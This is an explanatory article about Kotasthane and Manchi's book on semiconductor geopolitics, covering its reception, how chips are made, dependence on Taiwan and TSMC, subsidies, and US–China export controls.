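# When the Chips Are Down: Kotasthane and Manchi's book on the politics of semiconductors

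## The book, its reception and how chips are made

*When the Chips Are Down: A Deep Dive into a Global Crisis* is a short book by Pranay Kotasthane and Abhiram Manchi about the politics of semiconductors, the treated silicon chips that run phones, cars, weapons and most other electrical devices. Bloomsbury India released it in November 2023. Both authors are Indian engineers who had worked in the chip industry. They set out to explain why chip production runs through so many countries, how governments use that against one another, and what India, which designs many chips but manufactures very few, should do about it.

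Until about 2019, hardly anyone outside the industry gave chips much thought. Then the United States began to cut Chinese companies off from advanced chips, the pandemic left carmakers short of parts, and relations worsened between China and Taiwan, which does much of the world's most advanced chipmaking. The Takshashila Institution, the Bengaluru policy institute where Kotasthane works, says on its web page for *When the Chips Are Down* that by 2022 China, the US, India, the EU and Japan had all released plans worth billions of dollars for new chip plants. Kotasthane and Manchi call chips "meta-critical", meaning that they matter at once for geopolitics, the economy and progress in other technologies.

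In their conclusion, Kotasthane and Manchi expect public spending on chips to diversify the supply chain only slightly, and they expect governments to end up seeing interdependence in chips as a good thing, according to Kumar's summary in *Semiconductor Geopolitics* (2024).

### Who wrote it, and why

Kotasthane designed chips at Texas Instruments and Qualcomm for about seven years before moving to public policy, and he is now deputy director of the Takshashila Institution. In *The Semiconductor Wars*, a long interview with the writer Amit Varma on the podcast The Seen and the Unseen from around the time of the book's publication, he recalls that he had largely stopped thinking about semiconductors. He took notice again when Washington stopped American firms from supplying certain chips to ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, and then in 2019 did the same to the much larger Huawei.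 The repeated restrictions suggested to him that a part everyone in his old trade treated as a commodity had become a tool of foreign policy, the field he now worked in. He wrote his first piece on the subject that year and then built a course around it at Takshashila. On the last slide, he asked whether anyone wanted to help turn the course into a book.

Manchi, who was in the class, said yes. He worked for Infineon, a German chipmaker that had bought Cypress, his first semiconductor employer. He had the narrow job of getting outside software to work inside the company's own design process. He told Varma that he knew his own work but not where it fitted, which led him to look into the industry's history. The two men talked online every Monday at 9 p.m. for two and a half years, and had met in person once by the time of the interview.

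Kotasthane and Manchi split the writing. Manchi wrote most of the history, including how the American industry grew and how South Korea entered it. After reading an early chapter, Kotasthane decided that Manchi had the better voice for history and kept to the frameworks and comparisons, such as why India never got as far as other countries and why China's first attempts failed but its later ones did not. So the more contestable concepts are presumably his, such as "siliconcraft", the book's term for states' use of chips as an instrument of foreign policy.

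Kotasthane and Manchi had just finished a first draft when *Chip War*, by the economic historian Chris Miller, came out in 2022. It is the book on the subject that most readers will know. Kotasthane calls it quite good, but says that Miller follows individuals, whereas he and Manchi wanted to understand institutions, and in particular why some states become good at innovation and others do not. By his count, *Chip War* also contains the word "India" only twice. He had also been annoyed at Indian conferences where the hosts asked foreign experts whether India should build a fab (a factory that makes the circuits on silicon). He thinks outsiders can tell India what they learned from building their own fabs, but Indians should decide whether to build one.

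The first contrast is a matter of degree, because the newer book has protagonists too. Varma names two heroes in it, Morris Chang, who founded the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, and Richard Chang, who did something similar in China. The second contrast also needs qualifying. *India's Chip War*, an interview for the newsletter ChinaTalk (Schneider and Ottinger, 2024), introduces the book as a history of the Indian chip industry, but one chapter in eight is about India and the rest mostly cover other countries. The Indian element is the question behind the book, which is why a country that managed rockets and nuclear weapons did not manage chips. Miller co-hosted the interview and spent much of it pressing Kotasthane on why India never took the export-led route that Taiwan and China did.

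### Reception

The book came out with endorsements from three well-known Indians. Nandan Nilekani, who co-founded the software company Infosys and was the first chairman of the body that runs India's national identity system, called it an excellent framework for understanding the geopolitics of chips. C. Raja Mohan, a scholar of Indian foreign policy at the National University of Singapore, found it lucid and recommended it to students of the field. Vijay Gokhale, a former foreign secretary, went furthest, crediting the authors with showing why India lost its place in the semiconductor industry late in the last century and why it now has a chance to regain it. Publishers print only favourable endorsements, so these are weak evidence of the quality of the book's arguments.

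Reviews were more mixed. In *Geo-economics on the frontline*, a review for the newspaper Business Standard, Subhomoy Bhattacharjee (2023) at first doubted that a book on semiconductors could hold a reader for two hours, but finished it in one sitting. Bhattacharjee thought Kotasthane and Manchi had pulled together the scattered story of the industry in Taiwan, Japan, South Korea and China very well. They predict that technology companies will move closer to their own governments, citing Intel's decision to drop plans for a new Chinese factory under American pressure. Bhattacharjee wanted them to explain what this would mean for ordinary people's choices, and felt that they had left the future "somewhat undecided".

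Shree Kumar, a systems architect writing in the journal Indian Public Policy Review two months later, thought the closing chapter on the future was the best part of the book. Kumar seems to have been pleased to get a way of sorting the technology, the markets and the geopolitics, while Bhattacharjee seems to have been looking for consequences. Kumar also praised the book for covering the subject in under two hundred pages of plain prose, where *Chip War* is thrilling but long, and called it the first comprehensive treatment from an Indian point of view. But Kumar thought that Kotasthane and Manchi, as former chip engineers, could have mapped India's design sector in far more detail, and could have said more about how existing partnerships between countries are likely to affect the balance of power. Kumar also thought they overrated open-source hardware, and disputed parts of their advice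 to India.

A third review, Takshashila Institution's *Will the Chips Get “Up” in India?*, appeared on Takshashila's own website in January 2026. It recommends the book as a template for writing about the geopolitics of other technologies, such as biotech or quantum computing. It also contains the bluntest criticism in the three reviews, that the chapters can seem disjointed, more a set of well-researched thoughts than a single narrative. This is plausible, since Kotasthane and Manchi agreed on a structure and then wrote separate chapters. The reviewer adds that so much has changed in India since 2023 that the Indian story needs retelling at length.

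These voices are less independent than a list of them would suggest. Kumar hosted the institute's own evening on the book, according to Takshashila Institution's *Takshashila hosted a #BookLounge Discussion on When The Chips Are Down*. Takshashila also publishes the journal, with a grant from the Infosys Foundation, the charitable arm of Infosys, which Nilekani co-founded, according to Indian Public Policy Review's *About the Journal*. Indian Public Policy Review's *Editorial Board Members* lists the chief editor, Govinda Rao, as a counsellor at Takshashila. Bhattacharjee's is the only one of the three reviews that the institute did not publish. Varma told the authors that theirs was at least the best overall book on the subject, but he was speaking to a guest making his twelfth appearance and said he had only glanced at the competing books.

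The praise may still be sincere, and the reviewers closest to Takshashila raised the most detailed objections. Those objections deserve more weight than the compliments, because a friendly reviewer has little reason to invent a fault. None of the published reviews is a rigorous critique by a specialist with no connection to Kotasthane or Manchi.

The book got attention beyond Bengaluru. Vaishnav and Kotasthane's *India and the Emerging Chip Race* (2024) is a podcast episode that the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, devoted to Kotasthane in January 2024. The ChinaTalk interview followed a month later.

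There is no sign so far that any Indian ministry, parliamentary committee or official has cited the book. In May 2026, NITI Aayog, the Indian government's in-house think tank, issued a roadmap for the industry, *Future of India's Semiconductor Industry*. It thanks officials, executives from AMD, Intel and Micron, and a team from the consultancy KPMG, but names neither author nor Takshashila among its contributors. In April 2025, a parliamentary committee took evidence on the trade agreement that governs tariffs on electronics, a subject on which Kotasthane and Manchi have firm views. The Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology's *Impact of Information Technology Agreement in the new age* lists witnesses from ministries, a trade-law centre, an industry association and a business-studies academy, but none from Takshashila.

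The NITI Aayog roadmap recommends several things that Kotasthane and Manchi also favour, including chip packaging, older manufacturing processes and better use of India's design engineers. This overlap is weak evidence that the book influenced the roadmap, because such ideas were already in circulation. Kotasthane and Manchi themselves note that the government raised its subsidies for packaging plants in September 2022, more than a year before they published. *India's Semiconductor Revolution* (2025), a Press Information Bureau briefing, opens with Narendra Modi's line that "when the chips are down, you can bet on India", but this is a pun on an old gambling idiom and need not come from the book's title. The book may have had some influence, since Kotasthane teaches and writes constantly and ideas can spread through courses and conversations without being cited, but nobody has shown that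 it did.

### How a chip is made

Strictly speaking, a semiconductor is a material, usually silicon, that conducts electricity better than an insulator and worse than a metal. This middling conductivity is useful because engineers can treat silicon so that a small signal at one point controls how much current flows at another. Copper conducts too freely for such control, and glass hardly conducts at all. A device that controls current in this way is a transistor. It can act as an amplifier, in which the current rises and falls with the signal, or as a switch, in which the signal turns the current fully on or off. Enough switches together can do logic and arithmetic.

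The transistor's first purpose was to amplify telephone signals, which faded over long distances. Researchers at Bell Labs, the laboratory of the American telephone monopoly AT&T, built the first one in 1947 to replace the vacuum tube. Tubes could do the same jobs as transistors, but a machine that used them for simple sums filled whole rooms and drew enormous amounts of power.

Transistors had to be wired together, and the chance of a bad connection grew quickly in a circuit with a hundred or more. The integrated circuit, developed in the late 1950s, avoided this problem by putting the transistors and their connections on a single piece of silicon, which is what people now call a chip. Kotasthane told Varma that a chip held 64 transistors in 1965, when the engineer Gordon Moore made the forecast now known as Moore's law, while a recent iPhone processor has about 134 million on every square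 millimetre.

Production has three stages, which Manchi describes in The Seen and the Unseen as a relay race. The first is design, which depends above all on engineers. A team decides what the chip has to do and describes its circuits in a specialised language such as Verilog, much as programmers write instructions in ordinary code. Software then helps turn this description into a physical layout. Manchi compares the work to planning a city, with districts for different functions and roads between them. Most companies license some ready-made blocks from firms such as Arm, and the design software comes mainly from the United States.

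In the next stage, fabrication, a fab builds the layout in layers on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon, using light to print each pattern. The printing machines come chiefly from the Netherlands, and other equipment from Japan and the US. Each wafer yields many copies of the chip, each about the size of a fingernail. Fabrication needs a great deal of capital because smaller transistors require new machines and new research into how such tiny devices behave. By Manchi's figure, semiconductor companies as a whole put roughly 15 per cent of their revenue back into research, a share that only the drug industry exceeds.

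The bare piece of silicon that leaves the fab is fragile and has no electrical connections. In the third stage, workers and machines test it for defects, attach its contacts and seal it in the black casing seen inside phones. In an extract published by Scroll, Kotasthane and Manchi note that packaging plants cost a lot, though not on the scale of a fab, and employ many relatively low-skilled people, whereas a fab needs a sizeable skilled workforce. Many more companies compete in packaging than in fabrication. Kotasthane and Manchi expected that to change as packaging gets harder, with manufacturers stacking several pieces of silicon inside a single package.

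Companies differ in how many of these stages they do themselves. Intel has traditionally both designed and made its chips, so it is called an integrated device manufacturer. Nvidia, Apple and AMD only design chips. They are called fabless because they own no fabs, and they pay a foundry, a company that manufactures other companies' designs, to make their chips. TSMC is the largest foundry and makes the processors for every iPhone. It sells no chips of its own, so AMD and Nvidia can both give it their designs even though they compete with each other. Companies that do the last stage for hire are called outsourced semiconductor assembly and test (OSAT) firms. Some companies fit more than one category, such as Samsung, which makes both its own chips and other companies'.

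A process node is a generation of manufacturing technology, which the industry labels with a length in nanometres, or billionths of a metre. A smaller number means a newer process that packs transistors more tightly. The length once matched a real part of the transistor but is now little more than a name. The newest few nodes are called the leading edge and the older ones the trailing edge, though the older ones are not obsolete. In the Scroll extract, Kotasthane and Manchi point out that many of the components that handle radio and other analogue signals in phones, cars and medical equipment come from processes above 90 nanometres, which were already old when they wrote. A new phone therefore depends on both, with a processor from the most advanced lines in Taiwan and cheap parts from factories that stopped moving to the newest nodes years ago.

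## Why chip production is spread across countries, and how much depends on Taiwan

In the industry's early years, most chip companies designed, made and packaged their own products. Kotasthane uses two rules of thumb to explain why so many of them stopped. Moore's law holds that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, and Rock's law holds that the cost of a chip factory doubles about every four. Moore's law has held up well. The processor in the iPhone 15 has more than 19 billion transistors, according to Prateek Tripathi of the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank. Reaching that number from 64 in 1965 took about 28 doublings in 58 years, or about one every two years.

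### Costs and specialisation

Over twenty years, the number of transistors on a chip doubles ten times, a increase of about 1,000 times (2^10). The cost of a factory doubles five times, to 32 times the original (2^5). If a new factory makes as many chips as the old one, its cost per transistor is 32/1,000, or about 1/32, of what it was. Computing becomes much cheaper for buyers, but a company that wants to stay in manufacturing needs 32 times as much money to build a factory.

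This calculation assumes that both laws hold for the whole period, that factories last equally long, and that design, wages and materials cost nothing. Its least realistic assumption is constant output, and relaxing that assumption strengthens Kotasthane's case. Historically, a chip cost about the same to make however many transistors it held, according to Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Semiconductors* (2025). If a factory costs 32 times as much, it therefore has to make roughly 32 times as many chips to keep the price of each one steady. Hardly any company can use that many itself, but a foundry can sell them because it pools orders from Apple, Nvidia, AMD and hundreds of others. Those companies no longer have to pay for a new factory every few years.

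Buyers no longer gain as much from shrinking transistors as the calculation suggests. The Stanford review shows that the cost per transistor fell roughly in line with Moore's law from 2004 until about 2012 and then levelled off. If transistor counts doubled only every four years, the two laws would cancel out and the cost per transistor would not fall. Factories have still become more expensive. TweakTown's *TSMC begins work on 'world's most advanced' chip fab*, citing a Taiwanese newspaper, reports that TSMC's new 1.4-nanometre plant in the city of Taichung will cost $48.5 billion. So companies are still under pressure to specialise, even though prices no longer fall as much as they used to.

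Countries specialised along with companies. In The Seen and the Unseen, Kotasthane says labour was expensive in the United States and Americans disliked the pollution from early chipmaking. Taiwan had little design expertise but plenty of experience assembling electronics, and it accepted the pollution to get the industry. Packaging needed many workers, so it went to places in Asia with lower wages. According to the Stanford review, American factories made 37 per cent of the world's chips in 1990 and 12 per cent by 2021. Kotasthane cites an industry estimate that a chip now travels almost four times round the globe while being made.

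He calls this comparative advantage, the principle that countries gain by concentrating on whatever they give up least to produce. It fits packaging well, but it does not explain why a single Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the finest patterns, since several rich countries have good physicists and precision engineers. In Manchi's account, ASML needed fifteen to twenty years of funding from governments and from customers such as Intel, and about 150 products from other firms, to build a machine that sells for up to $200 million. When the upfront cost is that high and experience matters so much, the first company to succeed is very hard to catch. Comparative advantage alone would spread the work among countries, but a stage of production ends up with one supplier because of these economies of scale and learning.

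### Chokepoints

A country that imports its chips is less vulnerable if it can switch suppliers when one refuses to sell. Chipmakers have this option with sand, the source of silicon, because they can get it from several countries. Concentration is riskier because when most of the supply comes from one place, an accident there affects everyone. Kotasthane mentions drought in Taiwan and earthquakes in Japan, which could disrupt supply even if no government is hostile. A stage of production is a chokepoint only if someone can also refuse to supply it and customers can't find another source soon enough.

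Varma, summarising the book, lists software from the US, factories in Taiwan, equipment from the Netherlands, Japan, the US and Germany, and assembly in South-East Asia. ASML is the clearest chokepoint. Rakesh Kumar notes in *Why chips have become the world's most contested resource* (2026) that it is the only manufacturer of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which the most advanced chips require. (This Kumar wrote a history of chips and is not the Shree Kumar who reviewed Kotasthane and Manchi.) Design software is almost as clear a chokepoint. Manchi told Varma that two American companies, Cadence and Synopsys, dominated it, that anyone designing cutting-edge chips had to use one of them, and that open-source alternatives could handle only very basic chips.

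TSMC had over 60 per cent of the world's contract chipmaking in 2024 and 90 per cent of advanced chipmaking, according to the Stanford review. Samsung came second in contract work with around 13 per cent, and UMC, also Taiwanese, third with about 6. Companies that want older chips can try other foundries, but those that want the most advanced chips mostly have no alternative to TSMC. TSMC's power over its customers depends, however, on its own suppliers. The toolmakers it names for its American plant include the Dutch company ASML, the American companies Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, and the Japanese company Tokyo Electron. Any of those three countries could probably do TSMC serious harm.

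Ordinary assembly is the weakest entry on the list because, although it is concentrated in East and South-East Asia, many companies do it, and Shree Kumar notes that Vietnam became a competitor in a short time. Advanced packaging, which joins several pieces of silicon into one processor, has been a bottleneck for AI chips. *TSMC Expands Advanced Packaging Capacity in Southern Taiwan* (Qin and Yang, 2026) describes how TSMC is turning sugarcane fields in Chiayi county into one of the largest advanced packaging sites in the world. Packaging had earlier spread the industry beyond its most powerful firms, but advanced packaging is bringing some of that work back to them.

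### What "meta-critical" adds

Kotasthane and Manchi call chips "meta-critical" for geopolitical, economic and technological reasons. The US and China are rivals, and Taiwan is caught between them. Chip shortages do economic damage, as they did to carmakers during the pandemic. Fields such as AI and 6G communications also need better chips to advance.

Electricity easily passes the economic and technological tests, since no fab runs without it. It does worse on the geopolitical test, because most countries generate most of their own electricity and no foreign supplier could switch it all off. The definition therefore separates chips from electricity, but it would separate them less clearly from the imported fuel that many power stations burn.

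Rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics, are harder to exclude. China dominates the supply and has restricted it, and many technologies need them. A part's price is a poor guide to the damage its absence can do, as carmakers learned from cheap chips, so rare earths can matter even though countries spend little on them. In *Pranay Kotasthane on navigating an uncertain world*, a 2026 interview (Agarwal), Kotasthane puts India's annual imports at about $186 million, less than Americans spend on avocados. By the book's three tests, rare earths seem to be meta-critical too.

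A better way to distinguish chips from other resources is by how easily a buyer can find a substitute. Kotasthane tells Agarwal that a country's hold over a resource loses value once the country uses it against others, because the victims look for alternatives. He gives the example of natural rubber. When Japan occupied the plantations of South-East Asia in the Second World War, the West turned to synthetic rubber, which a German invention had made possible decades earlier but nobody had bothered to produce on a large scale. A country cut off from leading-edge chips has no comparable invention to turn to. Stockpiling also helps less with chips, because a metal stays useful in storage while a processor falls further behind with each new generation.

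Kotasthane says the three pressures have combined at this particular moment, so "meta-critical" describes the position of chips in the 2020s more than a permanent property of them. The term is also too broad. An AI processor passes all three tests, but the chip that controls a car window matters mainly to the carmaker. Kotasthane complains that governments now treat every chip as strategic, and applying the term to chips in general will not discourage them from doing so.

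### Whether Taiwan's importance is overstated

Governments often justify subsidies for new fabs by citing the danger that China will invade Taiwan and take control of the world's chips. Kotasthane told Varma that Taiwan is important to the industry but that politicians overstate how much, partly because companies such as Intel can use fear of an invasion to ask for public money.

His argument begins with yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. Some always fail because chipmaking is so delicate, but TSMC loses fewer than anyone else because its engineers have refined their methods over thirty or forty years. That knowledge lies in people and routines, so it can be moved out of Taiwan, and TSMC was already building plants in the US and Japan. An invading army would capture the buildings, but foreign companies would stop sending machines and materials. The book quotes Mark Liu, then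 TSMC's chairman, as saying that China could not use the plants without their staff and constant collaboration with companies abroad.

Capture looks even less likely now. Rakesh Kumar cites reports from May 2024 that ASML can disable its EUV machines remotely, and says the Dutch government ran simulations of an invasion to assess the risks. The US has considered evacuating TSMC's engineers.

Kotasthane has a good answer to the fear of a Chinese monopoly, but not much of an answer to the greater danger, which is that nobody would get the factories' output. A remote switch makes that more likely. Kotasthane concedes that there would be a shock, and he called Varma's summary of the subject "spot on" even though Varma had just said that losing access to Taiwan would be a huge humanitarian disaster. If TSMC makes about nine in ten of the most advanced chips, most of them in Taiwan, losing access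 would drastically shrink the supply of new phones, servers and AI systems until other plants could replace that output.

How long the shortage lasted would depend on how fast the know-how could move. His own premise that TSMC's methods took decades to develop suggests that other people are unlikely to learn them quickly. In the same interview he said that the US was short of talent rather than money, and that India might need thirty or forty years to get reasonably good at running fabs. TSMC can move faster than that by sending its own staff, so the best evidence of how long a transfer takes is what has happened in Arizona.

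TSMC chose Phoenix in 2020. Chen (2026), in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*, reported that its first fab there came online in 2024 and by July 2026 was increasing production of 4-nanometre chips and contributing to profits. Apple expected the number of chips made for it in Phoenix to pass 100 million by the end of 2026, according to Deutscher (2026), in *TSMC to invest $100B more in US chip infrastructure*. So Kotasthane was right that the know-how could be transferred.

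This expertise has been slow to move abroad, though. Cheng (2026), in *Rebuilding the American edge*, uses Phoenix as an example of how complicated it is to restore technical expertise that a country lost long ago. TSMC planned to start installing equipment in its second Arizona fab in the last quarter of 2026, and GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026) gives the second half of 2027 as the target for volume production of 3-nanometre chips there. TSMC began making such chips in Taiwan at the end of 2022, which puts Arizona nearly five years behind. The third Arizona fab is due to get its equipment in September 2027. TSMC's first plant in Japan, at Kumamoto, was built much faster and opened in early 2024, but it uses older processes of 12 nanometres and above, which require less expertise to be transferred.

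These results also come from peacetime, when the Phoenix plant has had constant help from TSMC's headquarters, researchers and experienced engineers in Taiwan. In a war, it might lose that help just when the rest of the world needed the plant to expand.

### What the subsidies have achieved

The book forecasts that subsidies will diversify the chip supply only slightly. One reason, Kotasthane told Varma, is that demand for chips is cyclical, and governments made their plans during the boom that followed the pandemic. In a slump, he thought, companies would struggle without Chinese customers and press to go back to the old pattern of trade.

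The AI boom has postponed that test. In July 2026, TSMC raised its forecast of sales growth for the year to over 40 per cent, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC announces additional US$100 billion investment in Arizona* (2026). Its planned investment in the United States has grown from $12 billion in 2020 to $265 billion. TSMC lists six fabs, two advanced packaging plants and a research centre in the current programme. In July it announced four more fabs, for 2-nanometre and newer processes.

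Some coverage gives a higher total. *Chip giant TSMC announces surprise $100B US investment* (Stimson, 2026) reported a further $100 billion, for a potential total of $365 billion, when work began on the fifth fab on 4 December. Donald Trump had announced the $365 billion figure at the ceremony, but TSMC said afterwards that it had added nothing since July, according to *川普喊3650億 台積電：仍2650億* (黃, 2026).

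The forecast of a slight change holds up well against what factories are producing in 2026, though it will look too pessimistic if TSMC builds everything it has announced. Rakesh Kumar still puts TSMC's share of advanced chips at more than 90 per cent, with most of its manufacturing in Taiwan. People have repeated that figure for years, and it is too rough to show small shifts, but one working fab in Arizona cannot have reduced dependence on Taiwan much.

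It is also doubtful that subsidies caused much of the expansion. TSMC can receive up to $6.6 billion under the CHIPS Act, the American subsidy law of 2022, which is about 2.5 per cent of its planned investment. According to TrendForce's *TSMC’s $265B U.S. Bet* (2026), fabs cost four to five times as much to construct in the US, so a grant of that size would cover little of the difference. The Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) credits the latest $100 billion to the trade deal that the US reached with Taiwan that January. Kotasthane and Manchi could therefore be right about subsidies even if Arizona becomes a major centre, because trade pressure and the demand for AI chips may have been the main causes.

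More American fabs would not make the world less dependent on TSMC as a company. Intel could do more to reduce that dependence. TrendForce cites reports that Intel is moving most production of the main processing part of one of its new chips back to its own factories, using its advanced 18A process.

Japan and Europe have made less progress at the leading edge. Japan has put large sums into Rapidus, a new company that made its first 2-nanometre test transistors in 2025 and was aiming for mass production in 2027. Europe lost its most ambitious project in July 2025, when Intel abandoned a German plant for which the government had offered about €10 billion. TSMC's joint venture in Dresden will make older kinds of chip, which may be more useful to European carmakers than leading-edge ones. Campanella (2025) argues that the US, too, should look beyond the most advanced chips to the rest of the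 industry.

TSMC's Taichung plant should start mass production with its 1.4-nanometre process in 2028. The company plans to bring the process to Phoenix eventually but has given no production date for its fifth fab there. For at least the next few years, anyone who wants the newest chips will probably still have to get them from Taiwan.

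## How governments use chips against rivals

Dependence on Taiwan is a fairly recent reason for governments to spend on chips. Kotasthane and Manchi trace this spending back to the Cold War and explain it with "creative insecurity", a term from the political scientist Mark Zachary Taylor's *The Politics of Innovation* (2016). A country is creatively insecure when external military and economic threats outweigh its political and economic divisions at home. The wider this gap, the more its government tends to invest in research.

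Research competes with everything else a government could pay for. Kotasthane argues in The Seen and the Unseen that a democracy by default prefers to raise its citizens' living standards, and that only an outside shock changes this. He told Agarwal that Taylor supports the idea by comparing Sweden with Denmark. The two have similar incomes and geography, but Sweden has more to fear from Russia and invests more in research.

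### Whether insecurity produces innovation

In October 1957, the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, and Americans could see it pass overhead. In response, the US government raised spending on education and research (by more than $100 million, according to Manchi) and set up NASA and the defence research agency now known as DARPA. The Apollo spacecraft later carried chips. At first the armed forces were the chip companies' only customers, so fear of the Soviet Union helped to pay for the industry.

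It is less clear that fear produced the inventions. Bell Labs built the transistor ten years before Sputnik, and Manchi thinks the project had begun about a decade before that. He gives much of the credit to AT&T's telephone monopoly, which let the company's researchers work for years without worrying about competitors. The government then made companies share the knowledge. Military contracts allowed officials to pass one company's results to others, and an antitrust case made AT&T give away about 7,000 patents. The Soviet Union surely felt just as threatened and built a city for chipmaking, but its engineers mostly copied American chips.

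Creative insecurity therefore seems to predict effort much better than success. Kotasthane more or less accepts this, since he told Varma that such state programmes fail nine times out of ten. Even the prediction about effort depends on how much weight is given to foreign threats and how much to domestic quarrels. Ten days before Sputnik, President Eisenhower sent soldiers to Little Rock, Arkansas, so that black students could attend a white school, and few people would have called the country united. Inferring a country's insecurity from its research budget would not test the theory, because the theory would then always appear to hold.

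The effort may also go into something other than research. In the Brookings Institution's *India's technology competition with China* (2023), Kotasthane applies the term to India after a 2020 border clash with China that killed 20 Indian soldiers. The government opened the space industry to private companies and began to subsidise electronics manufacturing. It also banned 59 Chinese apps and stopped favouring Huawei for 5G trials.

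The American dispute with Japan over memory chips in the 1980s fits the theory less easily, because Japan was an ally and the threat was commercial. American companies had shared their technology with Japanese ones, which then learned to make memory chips with fewer defects and sold them in the US for less than American companies could. Intel, Micron and Texas Instruments accused them of dumping, or selling at unfairly low prices. Ronald Reagan's government set minimum prices, demanded 20 per cent of the Japanese market for American companies, and imposed tariffs, which Shree Kumar puts at 100 per cent, on Japanese products.

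Manchi says buyers lost out in both countries. Americans paid more for memory, and Japanese customers bought American chips that were more expensive and worse than Japanese ones. South Korean companies undercut everyone and took over much of the market. The US government also gave a consortium of American chipmakers $100 million a year for five years. Manchi calls the results mixed, because much of the money seems only to have helped companies keep their prices down.

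The US still came out of the 1980s with a stronger industry, because Intel moved from memory to the more complicated logic chips that run computers. Kotasthane and Manchi treat this as a lucky side effect of the dispute, but Japanese competition probably contributed more to the move than American policy. If protection had made memory profitable again, Intel would have had less reason to switch. The dispute does not fully explain South Korea's rise either. By Kotasthane's own account, the country had been cutting import tariffs since the 1950s and had moved up from assembling electronics for American companies. High Japanese prices gave it an opening, which it could use only because it had already learned to manufacture.

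### Siliconcraft

Kotasthane and Manchi group the methods of siliconcraft, their word for using chips in foreign policy, by what a government is trying to achieve. The table follows Kotasthane's explanation to Varma. Kotasthane also mentioned a fourth objective, influencing a rival state's citizens, but gave no methods for it. He discussed side effects only for denial.

| Objective | Instruments | Unintended effects |
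|---|---|---|
| Deny chips to an adversary | Sanctions and export controls; limits on the movement of skilled workers; bans on military use; screening of investment | Controls strain foreign suppliers and are hard to sustain; research slows everywhere; bans on military use are hard to police and show the adversary what to build for itself |
| Outpace an adversary | Industrial espionage; poaching talent; partnerships; subsidies for domestic production; economic coercion; sharing skilled workers with partners; keeping the adversary dependent on one's own products | None given |
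| Make supply more resilient | Open-source hardware; mapping the supply chain; partnerships | None given |
| Influence an adversary's citizens | None given | None given |

The framework describes what states may do without recommending any of it. Kotasthane says that building partnerships to make supply more resilient appeals to him a lot, but he also includes espionage because governments practise it.

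Separating the objectives is useful because a policy can serve one and do nothing for another. A new fab in Arizona makes American supply more resilient without slowing China down, while a ban on sales to China may slow it down but costs American companies revenue. In *Resilience Without Decoupling*, Mayar (2026) argues that Washington often treats resilience and denial as a single goal.

American policy in 2022 also combined denying China technology with trying to outpace it. In September of that year, Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, said that being ahead of China in computing was no longer enough and that the US would try to widen the gap (Kotasthane 2023, *High-Technology Geopolitics in the Post-Pandemic World*). A few weeks later, the government restricted China's access to supercomputers, advanced chips and the means of making them. Kotasthane thought that governments had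 by then stopped considering the gentler option of keeping a rival dependent and a few steps behind.

### How China built its industry

China started a government chip programme in 1956 and made some progress, but fell behind as each generation of factories became more expensive. Unlike Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, China was not an American ally, so it could not get American technology. According to Kotasthane, it caught up only after it let foreign companies invest in the 1990s, trading access to its market for their know-how.

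Kotasthane and Manchi draw on Douglas Fuller's book *Paper Tigers, Hidden Dragons* (2016). Fuller divides the companies in China into neglected domestic firms with little state funding, favoured domestic firms treated as national champions, foreign multinationals, and hybrids, which were Chinese in character but had access to foreign money. Beijing expected the champions to lead, but the hybrids did better. This fits Kotasthane's view that a chipmaker improves only if it has to compete for customers abroad, which a company that depends on government money can avoid.

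SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, looks like a hybrid. Richard Chang, a Taiwanese-American who had worked at Texas Instruments, founded it in 2000, according to IndraStra's *Semiconductors at Stake* (2025). It has since become a symbol of Beijing's drive for self-reliance, so it now looks more like a national champion. Fuller studied a period when Chinese companies could still choose foreign money and equipment. The US has since closed off many of those choices, so his findings are much weaker evidence of how champions will do now.

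### Whether export controls work

Kotasthane doubted that the American controls could last. Washington forbids even foreign companies that rely on American technology to supply certain Chinese customers, so TSMC had to give up business with Huawei. He thought that in a bad enough slump, TSMC would find a way around the controls to sell to China.

That slump has not come. In June 2025, Taiwan's government put SMIC and Huawei on its own export control list. Thomas, in *Why Taiwan's chip blacklist matters more to India than it seems*, calls this largely symbolic, because American sanctions already restricted what TSMC could supply. Still, the listing suggests that the government is not looking for a way out.

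Washington itself has wavered more. Teer's *Tech War 2.0* (2025) reports that after Beijing cut supplies of critical minerals in 2025, Donald Trump lowered tariffs and allowed Nvidia to sell China its H20 and later its H200 AI chips. The controls did prove hard to sustain, but because China retaliated, not because suppliers wanted their Chinese customers back. Kotasthane told Agarwal that China's hold over rare earths would be gone by 2028. If he is right, Washington could tighten the rules again. Modern Diplomacy's *The Power of the AI Chip* (2026) reports that the US had already restricted shipments of chipmaking machinery to plants in China over the previous year.

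His warning that controls are hard to police was about chips that a country may buy for civilian use but not for weapons. Smuggling is a related problem. BISI's *Semiconductor Grey-Zone Warfare* describes how demand for AI chips is increasing pressure on unofficial channels. PBS News's *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* reports that Huang told a hearing on 3 December 2026 that he now believes people are smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips. Newsweek's *Jensen Huang hearing* reports that Huang said Nvidia had complied with the controls, and that a Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by him or the company.

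Nvidia has little to gain from admitting that smuggling happens, so his testimony is good evidence that it does. But it doesn't show how many chips get through, which matters more. If only a few did, Chinese companies would still pay high prices for too few processors, but large numbers would make the controls pointless.

Export controls are far easier to enforce on chipmaking machines than on chips. Kotasthane says it takes two aircraft to move one of ASML's most advanced lithography machines, which makes them very hard to smuggle. But the US needs Dutch cooperation to withhold them from rivals, and Bradford, Li and Waxman (2025) argue that ASML gives Europe great leverage of its own.

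Kotasthane's best-supported claim is his warning that denying a country technology encourages it to build its own capacity. SMIC made the 7-nanometre processor in Huawei's Mate 60 phone of 2023 without any extreme ultraviolet machines. The analyst Gregory Allen, whom IndraStra quotes, says SMIC was selling 7-nanometre chips by July 2022 at the latest and perhaps a year earlier. The broad American controls of October 2022 therefore cannot have caused this advance, though the earlier restrictions on Huawei and on lithography machines may have. China had also wanted to make more of its own chips before any of these restrictions.

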